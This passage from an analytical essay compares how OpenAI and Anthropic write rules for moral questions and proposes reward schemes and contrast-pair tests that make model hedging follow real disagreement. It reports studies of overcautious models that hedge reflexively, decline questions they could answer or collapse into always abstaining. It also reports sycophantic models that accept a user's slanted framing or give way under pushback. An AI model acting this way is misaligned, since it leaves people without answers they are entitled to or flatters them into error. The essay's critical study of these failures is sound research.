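OpenAI followed with a larger revision on October 29, 2026. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document is organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

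"Take a side" could mean giving the model's own verdict or arguing for a position the user has chosen. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) suggests the second meaning, because it reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective but that the model must not guess which one they want to hear. Neither report mentions the rule against false neutrality, so the examples in the table are evidence of OpenAI's policy in October 2025 but may not reflect its current wording.

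In one new example of the rule on guessing, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The approved answer gives the views of supporters and critics, and the rejected one slants the news towards the user's party. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint also applies to the older examples on false neutrality. A model can learn from them that tall people may play sports without learning how to handle the case of the prisoner with the bomb.

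The new version also covers a model whose conclusions contradict the consensus. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The model may raise considerations that people have overlooked, but the decision remains theirs. In 1688, a model under these rules could have presented the Quakers' argument to anyone who asked about slavery, which the Quaker meetings did not do.

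### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgment. It says that "good values" doesn't mean a fixed set of correct values, and it keeps firm rules mainly for cases where errors would have severe consequences or where people could exploit the lack of a rule. These rules forbid actions such as helping with a biological weapon, and don't sort moral questions into settled and contested. Of the four tests, Anthropic's approach is closest to the reasons test, while OpenAI's examples are more like the beginning of a list.

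One reason for this choice is that Anthropic believes training a model on even a narrow rule can change the model's broader picture of itself. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. A rule to present both sides of every moral question could have the same effect, and Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything" way.

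Under its constitution, Claude is also meant to have calibrated moral uncertainty, be reticent on hot-button political issues and avoid "epistemic cowardice". These aims can conflict, because calibration depends on evidence and reasoning, while reticence depends on whether the public is fighting over an issue.

Suppose, for example, that Claude weighed the arguments about abortion and came to a fairly confident view, as most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey did. It should still withhold that view by default, because abortion is so politically contested. Eating meat is less politically contested, so Claude could more easily share a view on it, even though philosophers are almost evenly split and the view would deserve less confidence.

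This is defensible if the purpose of reticence is to avoid swaying millions of people in political disputes, not to signal doubt. But users can't see this purpose, and if a model gives equal space to each side of the abortion debate, they may think it finds the arguments equally strong. Openly declining to give a view would avoid this misreading and satisfy all three requirements.

Reticence causes more trouble when a settled question becomes political. If a party began defending a practice that nearly all informed people condemn, the question would become politically contentious even though the arguments hadn't changed. A model that then declined to give a view would let the party's campaign make a settled question look open. The remedy is for models to be reticent only when informed people are divided as well as the public. That still requires a test for whether a question is settled, which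 a general appeal to good judgment doesn't provide.

OpenAI's argument for written rules is also an argument against relying on a model's judgment. If a model has only a broad goal, such as being helpful and safe, people can't debate where the boundaries should be, because the model decides. Anthropic concedes much of this, saying that relying on judgment makes models somewhat less predictable and transparent and their behaviour harder to evaluate, and that its constitution may be unclear or contradictory in places. Anthropic also judged that one Claude model hedged too much about its own experience, which is evidence that training doesn't always produce the behaviour developers intend.

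thezvi sees the two approaches moving further apart, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic describing a character. He regrets that OpenAI dropped a section telling its model to love humanity, which it had classed as style guidance. For moral questions, the gap may be narrower than that suggests, because OpenAI now asks for judgment where its instructions run out, and they run out on nearly every borderline question.

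Both companies could answer much of this criticism by publishing their verdicts on a few dozen borderline questions, with the reason for each. The prisoner with the bomb would be a good first case, because a company would have to say whether it bases its verdict on the arguments, the experts or the ban on torture.

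## Changing the reward and the tests so that hedging follows real doubt

If a company's model hedges too much, rewarding firmer answers may not improve its judgement. A Google DeepMind study from October 2026 came close to testing this, though unintentionally. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments because they expected a model that argues well to judge well. The model became much firmer, but its judgement did not improve.

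### Firmer answers without better judgement

The model, Gemma-4 4B, judged its own arguments. It compared every pair in both orders, and a preference that flipped with the order counted as a tie. The untrained model was a reasonable judge of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. It agreed with human ratings in 79% of the pairs where it preferred the same argument in both orders, and in 93% of those where the ratings differed most.

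The researchers then used three outside tests: moral scenarios with two possible actions, posts asking for everyday advice, and fables with five candidate morals. They also tried putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, which takes less compute than training.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
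| Indirect reply to a request for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable run |
| Calls a low-ambiguity scenario irresolvable | 5 of 587 | 3 of 587 | 32 of 587 |

The trained model gave firm answers but accepted the user's account of the situation. Suppose the husband who times his wife's trips to the grocery store asks a chatbot how to stop her overreacting. A direct reply that accepts his premise would confidently tell him how to calm her down, while a hedged reply might at least mention her side.

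The rise in accepted framing is small, and the measured rate depends on the scorer. The model scored its own replies on this measure. When a larger Gemma model scored them, the rate was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both scorers, but their scores often differed on individual replies. The fable result needs no judge, and its drop of 3.1 points is larger than chance would explain. The model also recognised ambiguity in the ambiguous scenarios slightly more often than before (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so it had not simply stopped detecting moral conflict.

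The four examples nearly eliminated indirect replies to the advice posts, so a company that measured only indirectness would have called them a success. For the scenarios, the researchers used different examples. Even when these came from low-ambiguity scenarios, the model declared more than six times as many consensus scenarios irresolvable as before. With randomly chosen examples, it declared 103 irresolvable. No single prompt produced both results, but a model can still become blunter in one kind of answer and more evasive in another, and a single measure of decisiveness would miss this.

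The study is limited because it trained only one small model, once per set-up, and no person evaluated the trained model's arguments. Two further runs, one with invented dilemmas and one that also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning, again made the model firmer without improving its judgement. None of the runs rewarded the model for matching disagreement, so the study can't show what that reward would do. But it is good evidence against making decisiveness itself the goal. A better reward would favour firm answers on settled questions but not on contested ones.

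### Scoring the verdict and the split separately

Disagreement-matched confidence uses one number to represent both how informed people divide and how sure the model is. The first remedy is to ask for the two separately and score each on its own.

| Question | Which position is better supported | How informed people divide |
|---|---|---|
| Was slavery wrong? | Yes. It treated people as property. | About 98 in 100 say yes. |
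| Is it wrong to eat meat? | I lean towards yes, because the animals' suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal. | Close to even. |
| Was slavery wrong? (asked in 1688) | Yes, for the same reason. | Most educated Europeans say no. |

The grader can easily score the second part by comparing the stated split with the panel's, using the Brier score. An answer such as "Views differ, though about 98% of philosophers condemn slavery" would get full marks for the split and none for the verdict, whereas a reward for confidence alone would not penalize the missing verdict.

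Scoring the verdict is harder because there is still no answer key. On settled questions, a company can check the verdict against the panel's near-unanimous answer. On contested questions, the company can ignore which side the model takes and grade its reasons, using expert lists like those in *MOREBENCH*, which gave nearly equal scores to strong arguments for opposite conclusions. Each grader should see only the part of the answer it scores. Otherwise, the verdict grader may start rewarding answers that mention the other side.

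This does not solve the problem in the row for 1688. If the panel also decides which verdict is right, a model still loses reward for being ahead of its time. A company could send well-argued dissents on settled questions to human reviewers instead of penalising them automatically. That would be slow, but such answers should be rare.

No one appears to have tried this on moral questions. The nearest trial is a system by Lu and colleagues that gives a label, a rationale and a confidence when judging sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. When a Llama model learned by imitation to give all three, its accuracy on sarcasm fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. The full method, which weights the parts differently depending on how much annotators agree, raised it to 85.6%. Human raters scored a Qwen model's rationales 3.99 out of 5 for how well they conveyed ambiguity, up from 2.85 before training.

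But in that system, the model's confidence refers to the label it chose, so it can't support one label while reporting that most people prefer the other. The system's reward also adds the scores together, so a higher score for the rationale can make up for a lower score for the confidence. A two-part moral answer would need a minimum score on each part as well as a total.

### Setting a price on the noncommittal answer

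Companies can also decide what a noncommittal answer earns. Suppose a committed answer earns 1 if it matches the answer of a randomly drawn panelist and loses c if it doesn't, while a noncommittal answer always earns b. If a share p of the panel gives the model's answer, committing earns on average

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c.

That is more than b when

p > (b + c)/(1 + c).

With c = 3 and b = 0, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. Raising b to 0.6 moves it to 3.6/4, or 0.90. The table applies both thresholds to the invented panels for slavery and meat and to two results from the 2020 survey of philosophers.

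| Answer | Share, p | Average reward for committing | Better choice at b = 0 | Better choice at b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery was wrong | 0.98 | 0.92 | Commit | Commit |
| First-trimester abortion is permissible | 0.817 | 0.27 | Commit | Hedge |
| Capital punishment is impermissible | 0.751 | 0.00 | Commit, barely | Hedge |
| Eating meat is wrong | 0.55 | −0.80 | Hedge | Hedge |

More credit for hedging therefore widens the range of questions on which evasion scores higher than a committed answer. It also weakens the incentive to commit on questions outside that range. A hedge about slavery scores 0.92 less than a committed answer at b = 0, but only 0.32 less at b = 0.6. The danger is greater if other parts of the reward also favour caution. If a separate grader adds 0.4 for caveats, the hedge scores 1.0 and beats the committed answer even on slavery. Before choosing b, a company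 should measure the total reward a noncommittal answer already gets from all its graders.

This rule dates back to at least 1970. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits C. K. Chow's work of that year with showing that it is optimal to answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. Researchers now use versions of the rule to stop models from guessing at facts. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and abstaining 0, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.75, this matches c = 3 and b = 0 with every reward divided by four. According to the paper, the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its own chance of being right.

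A moral version has the same weakness, because a model that can't tell questions like those about slavery from questions like those about meat can't apply the threshold to each kind separately. If a tenth of its training questions resemble slavery and the rest resemble meat, its average chance of matching a panelist is 0.593, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so it does best by hedging on every question. With an even mix, the average is 0.765, so it does best by committing to an answer on every question. The threshold works as intended only if the model learns the difference, which is another reason to balance the training mix.

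*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how abruptly a model can stop answering when the penalty for errors is too high. The paper trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. With a penalty of about 2.9, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if accuracy is above 75%. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and continued to answer 94% of problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and in both runs at that penalty it had stopped answering by step 80.

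The first of those results gives little reason to expect the same on moral questions, because the mathematics model got past the threshold by getting better at mathematics. When a panel splits 55 to 45, a model can't match a randomly drawn panelist more than 55% of the time, however much it is trained. If the training set is full of contested questions, the model's average match rate stays low, and a high penalty could stop it from giving committed answers at all.

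One response is to vary the credit for a noncommittal answer from question to question. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the threshold for committing is 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) proposes replacing the 0 with 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. If a company used the panel's share for p, a noncommittal answer would earn −0.96 on slavery and −0.10 on meat. Committing earns 2p − 1, so the threshold would still be 0.5, but the gap between committing and hedging would double on every question. This would strengthen the incentive to commit on both slavery and meat, so a company that wants hedges on meat would have to add some credit for them.

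It may be safer to leave the penalty out of training and apply a threshold afterwards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) compares two models. One is trained with a penalty to learn when to abstain. The other always answers and reports its confidence, earning a reward based on the Brier score, and a separate rule then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Both methods aim at the same decisions, but the first model can collapse into always abstaining. In a two-part moral answer, the stated split could serve as the confidence. A program could ask for a plain verdict whenever the split exceeds 0.75, and the company could change that threshold without retraining the model. Training with one fixed penalty gives a model only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out.

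### Telling a model the price is not enough

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt would take even less work. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,267 factual questions. Its prompts told OpenAI's GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The model answered 85% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention credit for "I don't know", 69% when it offered 0.2 points and 65% when it offered 0.8. By the formula above, those offers should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.9. Introducing the credit had a much larger effect than increasing it.

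When Zong and colleagues offered 40 points for "I don't know", abstaining always earned far more than a correct answer. The model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

Moon found much the same in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether they abstained.

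A high rate of hedging therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its doubts. The model may have learned only that hedging is allowed, which would still be reflexive hedging. Moon also tested a threshold applied outside the model. Raising this threshold can never produce more answers, but the method depends on good confidence estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the external threshold scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply offering "I abstain" as an option. A threshold tuned on well-known moral questions might likewise fail on unfamiliar ones.

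All these tests used factual questions. Pricing a noncommittal answer by a moral panel's split is still only a proposal.

### Credit only for hedges that say what the answer depends on

The third remedy is to reward a hedge only if it is specific to the case. For a parent who read a daughter's diary, this means giving credit for "It depends on whether you had real signs that she was taking drugs" but not for "It depends on your values", which fits every moral question, so a model can produce it without using any details of the case.

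This eases the problem with b. Suppose a vague hedge earns 0 and one that names the deciding consideration earns 0.6. The model can earn the 0.6 on meat by naming how much an animal's suffering counts. No such consideration exists for slavery, so the model can't earn the 0.6 there and the threshold stays at 0.75.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried a reward of this form on questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Saying "I don't know" to such a question earned 0.3, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, the same reply received a 1-point penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied that penalty.

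| Model | Answerable: "I don't know" | Answerable: right answer | Unanswerable: names what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 48.8% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 36.2% | 46.1% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

Without the penalty, the model learned to name what was missing but also declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered. Rewarding good hedges had spread hedging to questions that didn't need it, which is also the worry with moral questions. The penalty removed most of these unnecessary refusals, with a modest downside. A reward for moral answers would likewise need to penalize hedging on settled questions as well as give credit for good hedges on contested ones.

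The extra 0.7 had a smaller effect than one might expect. Without it, the model still named the missing information 50.2% of the time. Much of the skill came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated written examples. When Liang and colleagues left out that stage, the figure was 8.5%. A company should therefore write good examples of specific hedges before it starts rewarding them.

Explanations are also harder to check when the question is moral. A small model checked them during training, and Liang and colleagues compared its verdicts with a stronger model's in eight subjects. The two models agreed on 92.9% of medical explanations but only 67.7% of ethics explanations, the lowest rate of the eight, though there were only 31 ethics explanations. The reinforcement learning used mostly mathematical problems, where the missing information is usually a definite quantity.

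A panel could check this better. If a model's reply makes the verdict on the diary depend on signs of danger, the company can show its panelists the case with and without those signs. In the invented example, condemnation falls from 98% to 55%, so the consideration matters. For meat, the panelists can say how much they think an animal's suffering counts, and the company can see whether their verdicts differ accordingly. The model should get no credit for raising a point the user has already settled. A parent who admits to simple curiosity doesn't need to hear that danger might have changed the answer. Nobody seems to have built such a check, and it would be too expensive to run on every reply, but a company could use it to write the reference answers that an automatic grader needs.

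### Testing with contrast pairs

Each of these rewards could fail in ways the usual tests wouldn't detect. Contrast pairs like the two diary questions, one settled and one contested, would reveal more. Another pair might ask about a landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom and one who puts a visible camera in a shared hallway after a burglary. Because the subject, length and tone hardly change within a pair, a model can't do well by reacting to them. The panel should confirm that one question is settled and the other contested before anyone uses the pair.

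The results need separate error rates for settled and contested questions. Any hedge on the verdict is an error on a settled question, while a verdict with no sign of doubt is an error on a contested one.

| Model | Settled questions hedged | Contested questions given a flat verdict | All answers hedged | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 0% |
| A | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% | 40% |
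| B | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 10% | 40% |
| C | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 40% |

Model A hedges exactly as often as the ideal model, so its average hedging rate doesn't show that it hedges too much on settled questions and too little on contested ones. The overall error rate shows that something is wrong but doesn't distinguish A from B, which is dogmatic, or C, which hedges almost everything. Subtracting the hedging rate on settled questions from the rate on contested ones gives 20 points for all three models. To decide whether to penalize hedging more or less, the company needs to look at the two rates separately.

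*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a useful precedent. It combines 20 datasets, including the moral scenarios of MoralChoice, and labels every item by whether a model should abstain. It measures both how often models abstain when they should and what share of their abstentions are appropriate. Models rarely abstained without good reason, but on several datasets they often failed to abstain when they should have.

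That benchmark's scoring would need to change for moral questions. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that communicates uncertainty or caveats as an abstention, so "Slavery was wrong, though how much blame each owner deserves is harder to say" might count as one. A moral test should separately record the verdict, any hedge on that verdict and the space given to fringe positions. It should also pair settled moral questions with contested ones that match them as closely as possible, as three of the benchmark's mathematics and science datasets do with answerable and unanswerable questions. For those datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues copied answerable questions and removed the context needed to answer them, so each pair differs only in whether that context is present.

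Zong and colleagues asked their model for its best guess whenever it abstained. Doing the same here would help explain the errors. If a model hedges about the hidden camera but gives the panel's answer when pressed, it could already reach the answer and the hedge was a habit. If it gives the wrong answer, the problem is its judgement, and changing the penalty for hedging won't fix it.

Grading scales should be fine enough to show small changes in the answers. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) had a judge rate false balance from 0 to 3 as users expressed growing doubt about established science. The ratings hardly changed, but continuous measures of the wording showed that one Llama model asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as strongly to sceptical users. None of the three models drifted towards false balance. On moral questions, the share of words given to a fringe position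 would be a suitable continuous measure.

A committed answer should also survive pushback. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that, on factual questions, models gave way about 1.6 times as readily to pressure towards the right answer as to pressure away from it. On moral questions, they gave way about equally to both, even where at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer. A test that stops after one reply would therefore pass a model that condemns the hidden camera and then retracts when the landlord objects. Each settled question needs a second turn with a bad objection. Some contested questions need one with a good objection, to catch models that never change their minds, whatever the evidence.

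The tests also need a large enough sample. If a model hedges on 10 of 100 settled questions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. A company that wants to know which subjects trigger hedging will need many more pairs, and it will be tempted to search the results for striking examples. Madras and colleagues tested AI systems that search for patterns in another model's behaviour, and between 40% and 95% of the patterns those systems reported were false. Using half the questions to find patterns and the other half to confirm them, with a statistical correction for the number of patterns tested, cut the false share to around 10% but also lost about a third of the true discoveries. To apply this method to hedging, a company would write new pairs about, say, landlords or diaries before concluding that a model hedges more on those subjects than on others.
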